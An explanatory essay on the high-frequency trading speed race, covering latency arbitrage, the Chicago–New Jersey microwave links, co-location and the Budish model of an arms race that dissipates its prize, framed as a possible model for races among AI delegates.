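# The high-frequency trading speed race as a model for AI arms races

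## How one order beats another by a few microseconds

High-frequency trading is the buying and selling of shares and other securities by computers that send, change and withdraw orders within tiny fractions of a second. One of the strategies these firms use is close to a pure contest of speed. When a price moves in one market and everyone watching can tell that a related price elsewhere must follow, whoever gets an order in first takes the profit. Firms have spent heavily on winning this contest, and economists have studied it as an arms race.

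Some economists say trading firms each pay for speed that leaves them all no better off. An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, company or state, its principal, in dealings with others. If rival principals hand their dealings to such systems, will they end up paying for speed in the same way? And does the race to build AI follow the same logic?

### Orders, quotes and the spread

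In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), a study of the London Stock Exchange. Computers then took over quickly. *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), from the US share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cites 2009 press reports that put high-frequency trading at more than half of US share volume, or even 60%.

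US law has no exact definition of high-frequency trading, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). British rules have one, which comes from a European directive. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, lists three features of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*. The firm uses equipment meant to cut delays, such as a computer in the exchange's own data centre. Its system decides on individual orders without a human. And it sends orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate through the day. The delay that the equipment is meant to cut, called latency, is the time between an event and the arrival of the trader's order at the exchange.

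Most exchanges run a continuous order book. A trader sends an order that names a security, a price, a quantity, and whether to buy or sell. If the order can trade against one already waiting in the book, it does so immediately, at the waiting order's price. Otherwise it joins the book. If several waiting orders could fill a new one, the one with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. Traders can send or cancel orders at any time, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

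Suppose the highest price anyone is offering to pay for a share in some fund is $600.00, and the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell is $600.01. The one-cent gap is called the spread. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it back loses a cent to whoever posted those offers. A firm that makes a business of posting offers to both buy and sell is called a liquidity provider, or market maker. Market makers earn the spread for letting investors sell immediately instead of waiting for another investor who wants to buy.

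Spreads narrowed a good deal while computers were taking over trading. One study that the SEC cites found that the average spread investors actually paid on small trades in New York-listed shares was 10.2 cents in 1993–2000 and 2.2 cents in 2001–2008. Exchanges also switched from pricing in fractions to pricing in cents between the two periods, so computers were not the only cause. Aquilina and his co-authors criticize the speed race, but even they accept that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall.

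### One race, step by step

A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price set now. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade in Chicago. Funds that hold the shares in that index trade on exchanges with computers in New Jersey. Since the future and the fund follow the same index, their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute or an hour. But one of the two prices has to move first, so over a single millisecond the link breaks down completely, as Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary of the best-known research on the subject.

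Suppose the price of the future in Chicago jumps by the equivalent of five cents per share of the fund. Even light needs about four milliseconds to reach New Jersey, so nobody there can know about the jump any sooner. The firms that have paid for the fastest cables and radio links then all get the news at almost the same moment.

A liquidity provider has an offer in the book to sell 1,000 fund shares at $600.01. The offer is now a stale quote, meaning that its owner has not yet updated the price after public news. The owner's computer sends the exchange a cancellation while computers at several rival firms send orders to buy at $600.01, often with an instruction to fill the order immediately or drop it. Whichever rival gets the shares can sell them at $600.05 once the fund's price has caught up, making $40. Trading against a stale quote before its owner can cancel it is called sniping. The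 owner earns only $10 from buying 1,000 shares at $600.00 and selling them at $600.01, so one lost race wipes out the earnings from at least four ordinary rounds of business.

The order in which the exchange handles the messages decides the outcome. In London, Aquilina and his co-authors treat the outer edge of the exchange's network as the finish line, since a trader can't influence a message after that point. Machines called gateways then check and translate each message. A sequencer puts all the messages about one security in order, and a program called the matching engine processes them one by one. If the cancellation is first, the quote disappears and every sniper gets a notice of failure. If a sniper's order is first, the trade goes through and the quote's owner learns that it was too late to cancel.

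The first message to reach the exchange does not always win, because gateways take slightly varying times to process messages. In about 4% of the London races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's.

Some owners of stale quotes are too slow to compete, so another firm always takes the quote before they can cancel it. In the simplest account, though, the owner is as fast as the other firms and has a fair chance of cancelling in time. In the London data, firms outside the six that raced most had posted about 58% of the quotes that others took in races.

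### Why someone gains from news that everyone has

A sniper can win without seeing the news early. Suppose ten firms have identical equipment and receive the news at exactly the same instant, and one of them owns the stale quote. That firm sends a cancellation, the other nine send orders to buy, and all ten messages reach the exchange together. The matching engine can only process them one after another. If the order is random, the cancellation comes first one time in ten. The other nine times, the owner loses money to a rival that had no more information than it did.

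Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the speed race on a market design in which exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. Before computers, traders on a floor, within shouting distance of one another, followed "first come, first served" roughly, as a courtesy. A computer applies the rule literally, so one order always comes first, even when the difference is too small for a person to notice.

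Latency arbitrage is the profit from being first to act on information that many firms see at practically the same time. These opportunities are so mechanical and obvious that firms compete for them almost entirely on speed. Besides the Chicago future, they can arise from price mismatches between an option and its underlying share, or between government bonds with slightly different maturities. The simplest case is a single share that trades in many places. US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, according to the London study, and when the price changes enough on one of them, the quotes on all the others are stale.

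Economists had long known that liquidity providers also lose money when they trade with someone who knows more than they do. Kyle, and separately Glosten and Milgrom, published the classic models of this in 1985. An analyst might work out from shipping records that a company's sales are collapsing. She sells, and the liquidity provider buys from her at a price that will soon look much too high. Over many such trades, the provider learns to charge a wider spread to cover its losses. Sniping widens the spread for the same reason, since a firm that expects to lose some races must earn the money back from investors.

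The analyst, though, doesn't need to race. Nobody else knows what she knows, so she can sell over an afternoon, and her selling moves the price towards an accurate value that the market would otherwise have missed. The sniper in New Jersey acts on a price that anyone could see in Chicago. The fund's price was about to change anyway, and the owner's correction was on its way to the exchange.

The two kinds of trading also leave different traces. A firm trading on private information usually acts alone. In a race, several firms go for the same security at the same time, at the same price and on the same side, and some of them fail. Ordinary market data leave out the failed attempts, so researchers could not observe races directly. Aquilina and his co-authors obtained the exchange's complete message traffic, about 2.2 billion messages from the autumn of 2015, and looked for this pattern.

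The phrase "at the same time" in the definition is imprecise. No two messages arrive at exactly the same moment, so researchers have to choose how far apart two can be and still count as one race. The London study used limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds. These small gaps also make it unclear what counts as private information. A firm whose radio link brings it the Chicago price a millisecond before anyone else has private information for that millisecond. But unlike the analyst's rivals, its rivals are about to receive the same fact without doing any research.

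### How short these times are

A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, a microsecond a millionth, and a nanosecond a billionth. To measure human reaction time, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button when they saw a pattern appear on a screen, a task that required no decision. The average reaction took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays.

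The winner's lead in the London races averaged 79 microseconds, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. The lead is the time between the first message that succeeded and the first that failed. One press of the button takes about 2,700 times as long as the average lead. The most common lead was only 5 to 10 microseconds, but wider gaps pull the average up.

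| Event | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange fills a small order, January 2005 (SEC) | 10,100,000 |
| The same, October 2009 (SEC) | 700,000 |
| A person sees a signal and presses a button (Woods and colleagues) | 213,000 |
| Light travels from Chicago to New Jersey | about 4,000 |
| Nasdaq's computers handle an order, December 2009 (SEC) | 294 |
| Winner's average lead in a London race, 2015 (NBER) | 79 |
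| Winner's most common lead in a London race, 2015 (Aquilina and colleagues) | 5 to 10 |

A person can therefore write a trading computer's rules and switch the computer off, but cannot take part in a race.

The London figures are more than ten years old, and firms now compete over nanoseconds. Light travels about 30 centimetres in one nanosecond. *HFT stylized facts*, a study of the German exchange group Deutsche Börse from January to August 2025, uses nanosecond timestamps to sort traders into tiers by speed. Global Trading reports in *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* that some firms on Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange, send the beginning of an order before they know whether they want it. If new information then makes the trade unattractive, they withdraw the unfinished message nanoseconds later.

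### A race and an arms race

The word "race" can mean two things here, and the argument goes wrong if they are confused. A race is a single contest in which several firms react to the same signal and the first message to be processed wins. It ends almost immediately, and the average one in London was worth about £2. An arms race is the continuing investment by rivals in being faster or stronger than one another. It lasts for years, and firms spend the money long before they know which races they will win.

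Races happen often enough that small winnings from each one can pay for expensive equipment, at least until a rival buys the same equipment. There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies on the London exchange, so a firm that is reliably a few microseconds ahead can use that lead hundreds of times a day in each company's shares.

If every firm stopped buying faster machines, the races would continue, because quotes would still go stale and one message would still arrive first. A firm can also win most races and still lose money in the arms race if it spends more on equipment than the races bring in.

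## What firms built to become faster, and what it cost

### From Chicago to New Jersey

Much of the known spending on speed went into one route, from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges in New Jersey. A firm with a faster link on that route gets news earlier thousands of times a day.

Before 2010 the news went through ordinary fibre-optic cables, and trading firms had little control over the path. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who has studied high-frequency trading since about 2011, describes two faster routes in *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down to Nearly the Speed of Light* (2026), an episode of the podcast Odd Lots. Getco, a trading firm, joined stretches of existing cable into the fastest path available, known in the business as the "gold line". In 2010, Spread Networks opened a new cable, dug as close to a straight line as the company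 could manage. Press reports put the cost at about $300 million. According to Budish and colleagues, the cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Spread's lead didn't last. By that autumn, another company held all the licences for a secret microwave route. By early 2015, microwave links had cut the round trip to about 8.1 milliseconds, which made the cable obsolete for racing.

*Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) found traces of these changes in market data from 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. Each time the future's price changed in Chicago, the researchers tracked how orders for an S&P 500 fund changed on Nasdaq in each of the next 30 milliseconds. In the earliest data, they found no significant response before 7 milliseconds. By August 2012, the first responses came after 3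 to 4 milliseconds.

Light in a vacuum travels 299,792 kilometres a second. The Chicago exchange's computers in Aurora, Illinois, are 1,179 kilometres from Nasdaq's in Carteret, New Jersey, so a signal needs at least 3.93 milliseconds to travel between them, or 7.86 for the round trip. The round trip took 16 milliseconds on the old cables, about 8.1 more than the minimum, and 8.1 milliseconds on the microwave links, about 0.24 more than the minimum. In roughly five years, firms had removed about 97% of the delay above the minimum.

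Around the start of 2012, prices in New Jersey began to respond to trades in Chicago in less than 3.93 milliseconds, before news of the trades could have arrived. Laughlin and his co-authors suggest that some firms' algorithms had learned to predict the next move in the futures price, perhaps from the orders waiting in Chicago. Another possibility is that firms were sending orders to both places on a shared timetable.

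### Why radio beats glass

Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, while air hardly slows it. In *Engineered Simultaneity*, a paper on how distance affects share prices, Borrill (2026) puts the trip from Aurora to New Jersey at 5.9 milliseconds through a perfectly straight glass fibre. Spread's cable took 6.65 milliseconds, so a straighter cable route could have saved less than a millisecond more.

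| Link, one way | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Fastest cables, April 2010 (Laughlin and colleagues) | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| Spread Networks' cable, August 2010 (Laughlin and colleagues) | 6.65 |
| A perfectly straight glass cable (Borrill) | 5.9 |
| Licensed microwave networks, 2012 (Laughlin and colleagues) | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Light in a vacuum, Aurora to Carteret | 3.93 |

A microwave link has its own difficulty, which is that the signal travels in a straight line and the Earth's surface curves. Builders therefore use a chain of towers, each with a radio that receives the signal and sends it on. With towers about 100 metres tall, each hop can cover at most about 70 kilometres of flat ground, and well-planned routes need 20 hops or more. The delay above the light-speed limit then has two parts:

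extra delay = (number of hops × delay per radio) + (extra distance ÷ speed of light)

Laughlin and his co-authors applied this formula to 15 routes reconstructed from public licence records, assuming a delay of 10 microseconds per radio. A route licensed to Jefferson Microwave had 20 hops and was 9 kilometres longer than the shortest possible path. Its extra delay was 230 microseconds, 200 from the radios and 30 from the added distance. A route under the name Thought Transmissions had 81 hops and 122 extra kilometres, giving an extra delay of about 1,216 microseconds.

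AT&T opened a microwave relay between New York and Chicago in 1949, but most radios on sale in 2010 added tens or even thousands of microseconds at every hop, because they had been designed for reliability and capacity rather than low delay. Within two years, at least thirteen manufacturers had developed low-delay equipment. By 2018, when *cISP* proposed building a general internet service from microwave links, each radio added only a few microseconds.

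### What the links cost

Installing one microwave hop cost between $100,000 and $250,000, and Laughlin and his co-authors thought trading networks were near the top of that range because they used custom equipment. At $250,000 a hop, Jefferson's 20 hops would have cost $5 million and Thought Transmissions' 81 about $20 million, even though Jefferson's network was faster. Each hop a planner left out saved both money and time, so skill in choosing towers mattered more than a large budget.

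The total was high because so many companies built the same thing. The 15 routes had a combined 554 hops, which cost about $139 million at $250,000 each. Tower owners charged roughly $100 a month for each vertical foot an antenna occupied. The study estimated that this rent, along with power, maintenance and other running costs, added another $100 million over five years. Including Spread's cable, the total cost exceeded $500 million, about what the study estimated traders could have earned from the faster signal in that one S&P 500 fund during the period.

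Together, the 15 networks could carry about 3.4 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what a fibre cable carries. That was enough because a message that a price has gone up or down needs only a few bits.

Most of the firms that built microwave links lost the race. MacKenzie (2019) reports in *Just how fast?* that firms had built 17 competing links since 2010 and that only three firms were still in the race. In *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020) counted nine working networks in April 2020. These may have had fewer than nine owners, since one owner can hold licences under several names, and the slowest network was almost half a millisecond slower than the fastest. One licensee, National Tower Company, built a route in 2013, improved it over the next two years, and had abandoned it by 2018.

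Laughlin and his co-authors also list projects on longer routes, citing press reports for the costs. A cable between Singapore and Tokyo cost about $430 million and saved 3 milliseconds. Another between New York and London, at about $300 million, was to save about 6 milliseconds.

### A faster link that sometimes fails

Engineers usually value reliability over speed in a communication link. A trading firm may still prefer a microwave link for its speed, even though rain, equipment faults and changes in the air can all interrupt it.

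*Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (Karzand and Varshney, 2015) uses a simple game to show why a firm might accept more mistakes in order to act sooner. Two firms each receive a noisy signal that means either "buy" or "sell". A firm that listens for longer makes fewer mistakes, but only the first to act can profit. Suppose a correct trade earns V, a wrong one loses V, and the first firm's chance of a mistake is p. Its average profit before costs is then (1 − p)V − pV, or (1 − 2p)V. If it is wrong one time in ten, it still makes 0.8V on average, while the second firm makes nothing even if its signal is perfect.

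If a rival listens for a certain time, a firm usually profits by listening for slightly less time. The two firms keep shortening their listening times until trading any earlier would lose money, or would earn less than half the profit from trading at the same moment as the rival. If one firm has a better link, the other's best choice is not to compete.

The model doesn't include links that go down completely. When links can fail this way, reliability has some value, but only for the firm with the next-fastest link. Suppose the fastest link works 90% of the time and two slower links never fail. The faster of those two wins the remaining 10% of races, and the slower one wins none.

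Something like this may explain the survival of Webline Holdings, which in 2020 was about 10 microseconds behind the leader, New Line Networks, on the path to Secaucus, New Jersey. Webline had shorter hops, more alternative paths and lower frequencies, which bad weather disturbs less. Bhattacherjee and his co-authors speculate that Webline could be the faster network in bad weather. The most competitive firms may pay for both networks. Even in bad weather, a radio network's main rival is usually another radio network, since *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2022) found in tests on a trading network that microwaves still reliably beat fibre.

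### Lasers, shortwave and hollow glass

The exchanges in New Jersey are also far enough apart for firms to race between them. Light takes 186 microseconds to travel the 56 kilometres between Carteret and Mahwah, where the New York Stock Exchange has its computers, and a signal in glass fibre takes about 280. MacKenzie (2014) reported in *Be grateful for drizzle* that infrared lasers were starting to carry market data through the air over New Jersey. A perfect link through the air would save up to 94 microseconds over fibre on that route, which is more than the winner's average lead in the London races.

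Oceans are too wide for chains of microwave towers, and even the English Channel is difficult to cross. In 2016 two companies owned by trading firms applied to build masts 300 metres tall on the coast of Kent, which would have put a microwave link on the shortest path between London and Frankfurt. The local council refused, and the links had to cross further south, which made them about ten microseconds slower.

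Shortwave radio can cross an ocean because the ionosphere, a layer high in the atmosphere, reflects part of the signal back to Earth beyond the horizon. It carries very little data, and solar flares or nightfall can disrupt it. In 2019 MacKenzie expected shortwave to connect Chicago with London and Frankfurt much of the time, but thought a direct link to Tokyo or Singapore would probably never be feasible. A Sydney firm, Nine Mile Financial, is now trying to bring Chicago prices to Australia by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, according to Finance News Network's *High-Frequency Traders Chase Speed of Light*. It is hard to tell how well this works, because the article gives only the founder's account and no timings.

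Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of solid glass. According to Franco in *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*, the Chinese manufacturer YOFC claims about 31% less delay than ordinary fibre. YOFC already operates a trading link between the Shenzhen and Hong Kong exchanges with a round trip of less than a millisecond. If the 31% holds, a signal would take about 4.1 milliseconds to travel one way through a perfectly straight hollow-core cable from Aurora to New Jersey, close to microwave speed and with far more capacity. But real cables have to bend around obstacles, and even a detour of a few kilometres would matter. The fibre is also difficult and expensive to manufacture at scale, and joining it to ordinary fibre weakens the signal.

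### Inside the data centre

Once the long-distance links were nearly as fast as light, the remaining differences in speed were at the two ends. Firms had been moving closer to exchanges since before 2005. Island, an electronic market that started in the 1990s, could match orders in two milliseconds, about a thousand times faster than an older rival. Dave Cummings, the owner of the trading firm Tradebot, realized that trading on Island with computers in Kansas City put him at a disadvantage. Firms like his moved their machines into Island's computer room or into offices in the same building. This practice is called co-location, and exchanges now sell it as a service.

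MacKenzie told Odd Lots that some traders initially drilled holes in walls to shorten their cables. The major exchanges now require cables of equal length inside the data centre, and coil up the extra fibre for firms whose computers are close to the matching engine.

The rule did not cover the land outside the data centre. The Chicago exchange didn't let the three remaining microwave firms put dishes on the roof, so they used towers several hundred metres away. The cable from building to tower delayed their signals by perhaps a microsecond. An affiliate of Jump Trading, a large high-frequency firm, then paid $14 million for a field across the road and put two small antennas on it. Its two rivals built their own antennas near the data centre, and MacKenzie writes that they "had no alternative". The data centre's owner later put up a 100-metre tower inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer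 than any of these antennas. MacKenzie expected all the competing firms to rent space on it and pay whatever the owner asked, though he couldn't find out how much that was.

Trading teams within some firms also competed with each other for speed. MacKenzie found that in firms with separate teams, the most profitable ones were likely to get the available capacity on the microwave links and perhaps the newest machines. Founders usually still ran the firms, and in the early days a trader could buy a faster server on a personal credit card and have it installed within about ten days, when six months would have been good at a bank.

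A co-located firm also needs prices quickly. US exchanges send their best prices to a service that combines them into one public feed, but each price has to reach that service before it can be sent out. Exchanges also sell direct feeds of their own data, which skip this step. In figures from 2015 and 2016 that Borrill cites, direct subscribers saw a new price within tens of microseconds, while users of the combined feed saw it after about 1,128 microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster.

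When a price arrives, a computer has to read it, decide what to do and send an order. Ordinary software does this on a general-purpose processor, but for the simplest decisions firms use field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. Such a circuit can check a price while the message is still coming in and send an order that the firm prepared beforehand.

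MacKenzie has regularly asked people in the industry for the shortest time a firm takes to respond to a signal. In 2011 the answer was 5 microseconds. In 2018 Eurex published data that put it at 84 nanoseconds, about sixty times faster. By comparison, the software tested in *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) takes about a microsecond just to update its record of the Chicago order book, before any decision to trade.

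Nanosecond differences matter only if the exchange processes orders in the sequence they arrive, which the London exchange did not always do in 2015. Borrill describes a newer arrangement, based on an account by John Lockwood of the trading-technology company Algo-Logic Systems. The exchange timestamps each order to the nanosecond at the edge of its network and later sorts orders by those timestamps, so an order that arrives a few nanoseconds earlier stays ahead.

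### Speed against the clock and speed against a rival

A firm's absolute speed is how long it takes to respond to an event, and its relative speed is how far it is ahead of or behind its fastest rival. Bhattacherjee and his co-authors estimated that the fastest network from Aurora to Secaucus took 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 and 3.962 in 2020, against a minimum of 3.955. These estimates exclude delays in the radios. The fastest time improved by less than 1% over that period, but the ranking kept changing. In 2020 New Line Networks led a newcomer, Pierce Broadband, by 0.4 microseconds, about one ten-thousandth of the travel time.

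A firm can fall behind without becoming any slower. Laughlin and his co-authors calculated how fast a link had to be to capture 95% of the profit available from the Chicago signal in the S&P 500 fund. At the start of their data, 8 milliseconds was enough, but two years later a firm needed 5. Anyone who had kept the same cable throughout had lost much of the opportunity.

Coiling fibre so that every firm's cable is the same length slows the closest firm, but it stops a better spot in the room from deciding races. By contrast, when all three microwave firms moved their antennas closer to the Chicago data centre, each paid to save about the same amount of time, roughly a microsecond.

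In March 2026, MacKenzie told Odd Lots that firms were still competing over nanoseconds and that he could imagine a race over picoseconds, or thousandths of a nanosecond. But he was fairly certain that trading systems were no longer getting faster at an increasing rate. He thought this was probably because a firm has to earn back what it spends on speed, and the profits available from these price gaps are perhaps a few billion dollars.

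## Why each firm pays for speed although all would gain by stopping

Trading firms as a group lose money if they spend more on speed than they can earn from price gaps. Budish and colleagues built a simple model in which competition drives spending up to that limit. They wanted to explain price data in which years of faster technology had not made the gaps smaller or rarer. Every firm in the model acts sensibly, yet each firm that buys speed makes no profit.

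### The model

One stock trades on one exchange with a continuous order book. Everyone can read the stock's exact value from a public signal, much as the Chicago future shows the value of the fund in New Jersey. The signal is usually constant but occasionally jumps up or down. Investors arrive at random moments, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately for reasons unrelated to the signal.

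The other players are N trading firms, which care only about profit and all pay the same amount for the same fast equipment. Each firm can either be the liquidity provider, which offers to buy below the share's value and to sell equally far above it, or wait for the signal to jump and try to snipe the provider's outdated offers.

The provider therefore earns half the spread from each investor. When the signal jumps by more than half the spread, one of the provider's offers becomes a stale quote, and all N firms race to reach it with equal chances of winning. The provider cancels the quote in time with probability 1/N, and another firm snipes it with probability (N − 1)/N.

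Let I be the number of investors who arrive per minute, h half the spread, and J the number of jumps per minute. Let G be the average profit that a jump offers to a sniper, counting a jump too small to exploit as zero. Before the cost of equipment, the firms' average profits per minute are:

liquidity provider: I × h − J × G × (N − 1)/N

each sniper: J × G × 1/N

These two amounts have to be equal, since any firm can switch jobs. If posting quotes paid better, a sniper would post slightly better prices and take over the business. If sniping paid better, nobody would want to post quotes until the spread had widened. When the two are equal, N drops out and leaves a condition for the spread:

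I × h = J × G

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the prize, the total profit available from winning races. The provider loses only (N − 1)/N of the races, but it has to collect the whole prize from investors because a firm that posts the quote also gives up its one-in-N chance of sniping another firm's quote, and the spread has to make up for that as well.

The remaining question is how many firms buy speed. If speed costs each of them c per minute and anyone can enter, firms keep coming until neither job makes a profit:

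each sniper: J × G × 1/N = c

liquidity provider: I × h − J × G × (N − 1)/N = c

Combined with the spread condition, both equations reduce to N × c = J × G. The firms' combined spending on speed, N × c, equals the prize, J × G, so the number of firms is the prize divided by the cost of speed. Economists say a prize is dissipated when competitors use it up by spending to win it, and in this model the whole prize is dissipated.

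### An example with numbers

A tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. Suppose that 9 investors arrive every minute, that the signal jumps once a minute by 10 ticks, and that speed costs each firm 1.5 ticks a minute. A sniper gains 10 − h ticks from a jump, where h is half the spread, so the spread condition is 9h = 10 − h. Then h is 1 tick and the prize is 9 ticks a minute, which covers the cost of speed for 9 / 1.5 = 6 firms.

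The provider collects 9 ticks a minute from investors. It loses 9 ticks in five races out of six, or 7.5 a minute on average, which leaves 1.5 to pay for its equipment. Each of the five snipers wins one race in six, so it also earns 1.5 a minute and spends it on equipment. All six firms break even, and together they spend the full 9 ticks from investors on equipment.

If the cost of speed halves to 0.75, twelve firms enter instead of six, and together they still spend 9 ticks a minute. The provider loses eleven races out of twelve instead of five out of six, but the spread doesn't change, so the cheaper equipment doesn't save anybody any money.

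### The prisoner's dilemma

With only two firms in this market, the prize is still 9 ticks a minute, since neither the number of firms nor the cost of speed affects it. If both firms stay slow, they split the prize and earn 4.5 each. If one buys speed, it wins every race and keeps 7.5 after paying for its equipment. Its slow rival earns nothing, because any quotes it posts lose as much to sniping as they bring in from investors. If both buy speed, they split the prize again and keep 3 each.

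| One firm's profit per minute, in ticks | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 4.5 | 0 |
| Firm buys speed | 7.5 | 3 |

A firm earns more by buying speed whatever its rival does, so both buy it and end up with 3 ticks instead of the 4.5 they would have if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has one choice that is better for it whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all chose differently.

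The 3 ticks of profit then attract a third firm, and others follow until six firms are breaking even. If all six agreed to give up their fast equipment, each would earn 1.5 ticks a minute instead of nothing. But any one of them could break the agreement and make 7.5. An outsider that had never signed it could do the same. (A firm that drops out alone neither gains nor loses, since it was only breaking even.)

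Only the owners of the trading firms would gain from such an agreement. Investors would still pay a spread of 2 ticks, because slow firms can snipe one another just as fast ones can, and a slow provider needs the same income to cover its losses. The trading firms would keep the 9 ticks they now pay the people who build and run their equipment. This is why Budish and his co-authors want exchanges to replace the continuous order book with batch auctions, rather than persuade firms to slow down.

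### Why faster machines don't change the prize

The spread condition doesn't depend on how fast the firms are. If they all cut their response time from 5 milliseconds to 5 microseconds, the signal still jumps by 10 ticks once a minute, and each jump is worth as much to the winner as before. The prize changes only if the jumps or the flow of investors change.

| Change to the example | Half the spread | Prize per minute | Firms |
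|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Every firm becomes a thousand times faster at the same cost | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Speed costs half as much | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Jumps are 20 ticks instead of 10 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Three jumps a minute instead of one | 2.5 | 22.5 | 15 |

A livelier market therefore supports a bigger arms race, but a faster market does not. Progress doesn't end the race either, because when a new technology makes the old one useless, firms use the new one to compete for the same prize. This is why Budish and his co-authors call the arms race "never-ending". The amount firms can spend each year is still limited, which agrees with MacKenzie's explanation of why trading systems no longer get faster at an increasing rate.

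In the model, the number of firms in the race equals the prize divided by the cost of keeping up. The microwave race between Chicago and New Jersey may therefore have shrunk from 17 links to three firms because keeping up became more expensive or because the prize on that route fell. The number of firms alone cannot show which it was.

### Where the price jumps come from

These results depend on the assumptions that the signals are public and come from outside the market, the firms are identical, anyone can enter, and each firm decides only once whether to be fast. Other economists have changed each of these assumptions, and some of the results hold up better than others.

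In Kuhle's model (2019, *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*), price jumps come from investors whose orders arrive at different times. He disputes the view that the jumps come from outside the market. An investor who wants a lot of shares splits the order between two exchanges, because buying everything in one place would push the price up too far. But the two parts travel over ordinary connections with unpredictable delays. A fast firm that sees one part trade knows the other is on its way. It reaches the second exchange first, buys the shares the investor was about to buy, and sells them to the investor at a higher price.

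Kuhle considers an investor in Albany, New York, who splits a trade between New York City and Chicago. The investor's messages take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York City and 103 to reach Chicago, with wide variation, while a fast firm can send a message between the two cities in about 4 milliseconds. If the investor sends both parts at once, then in about 96% of trades the fast firm has time to see the first part and reach the other city before the second arrives. The investor does better by delaying the New York part, because revealing the trade early costs less in the larger Chicago market. With the best delay, about 98% of trades appear in Chicago first. Budish and his co-authors had found that about 89% of the opportunities in their data began with a price change in Chicago, and took this as a fact about the market rather than something to explain.

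In Kuhle's model, the prize does depend on speed. A fast firm can exploit a split order only if the parts arrive further apart than its own travel time, so a faster link exposes more orders. But 96% are already exposed, so a faster link can add few more. Investors could shrink the prize if exchanges let them specify exactly when an order should trade. Kuhle calculates that a delay of 150 milliseconds would make more than 99% of the Albany investor's trades happen simultaneously.

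Split orders can't be the whole explanation. A surprise interest rate decision by a central bank makes quotes stale in many markets at once, even if nobody has split an order. For such price jumps, the original assumption seems right.

### When some firms are slower

In the equilibrium that Budish and his co-authors studied, only fast firms post quotes. In the London data, though, the six leading firms did about 80% of the taking in races, but most of the quotes taken came from other firms. Aquilina and colleagues show that the same model has another equilibrium, in which slow firms post quotes too.

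A slow provider loses every race. In the numerical example, it collects 9 ticks a minute from investors and loses 9 ticks a minute to snipers, so it breaks even without buying equipment. All six fast firms are now snipers, and each wins 1.5 ticks a minute, exactly the cost of speed. A fast provider at the same spread would also break even, so neither kind of firm can drive the other out. The spread, the prize and the number of fast firms are the same as before.

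This version also allows firms to specialize. A fast firm earns the same from quoting as from sniping, so it has no reason to do both equally. Four of the six leading firms in London had a much larger share of the sniping than of the quotes.

Lasting speed differences among the fast firms are harder to fit into the Budish model. A firm that was always a few nanoseconds ahead would win the whole prize, and its rivals would have no reason to keep paying for speed. *Speed Acquisition* studies a market in which investors choose both how fast to be and how much information to acquire, and these choices leave some faster than others. Information then reaches the price in stages, and in the long run the price reflects less of it. However, these investors gather their own information, whereas everyone in the Budish model sees the same signal.

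### When entry is difficult or investment is risky

A newcomer to the microwave race needs licences, towers near the exchange and engineers who know how to build a route. Suppose these obstacles limit the number of firms in the example to three. Each wins 3 ticks a minute and pays 1.5 for speed, so together they spend half the prize and keep the rest as profit. They still face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would keep all 3 ticks if they all stopped paying for speed. The dilemma can therefore arise without free entry, although firms spend the whole prize on speed only when entry is free.

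Exchanges can also affect the cost of speed, since they sell co-location and direct data feeds. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* extends the model to exchanges that sell speed and keep part of the prize. If an exchange in the example charged each fast firm 1.5 ticks a minute on top of the firm's other costs, three firms would enter instead of six. They would still pay 9 ticks in total, but half of that would go to the exchange.

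The Budish model also treats the cost of speed as rent that a firm can stop paying at any time. But the owner of a cable between Chicago and New Jersey could not get its money back when microwave links arrived. In *Equilibrium Investment in High-Frequency Trading Technology*, Delaney (2017) asks when a slow trader should invest, given that it already competes with fast traders to get its orders filled. She uses the theory of real options, in which the opportunity to invest has a value that a firm gives up by investing.

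A firm that worries conditions may get worse will want a margin above its costs before it buys speed. At least for a while, this would leave fewer fast firms than if each firm bought as soon as it could break even. The fear that a rival will get there first pushes firms to buy sooner, and that fear is hard to ignore in a race for speed.

### When speed is useful in itself

In the Budish model, speed is useful only for winning races. In *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011), speed makes an institution more likely to find someone to trade with, because shares trade in many places and good offers disappear quickly. A fast institution also learns news about the share before slow institutions do, and profits from this at their expense.

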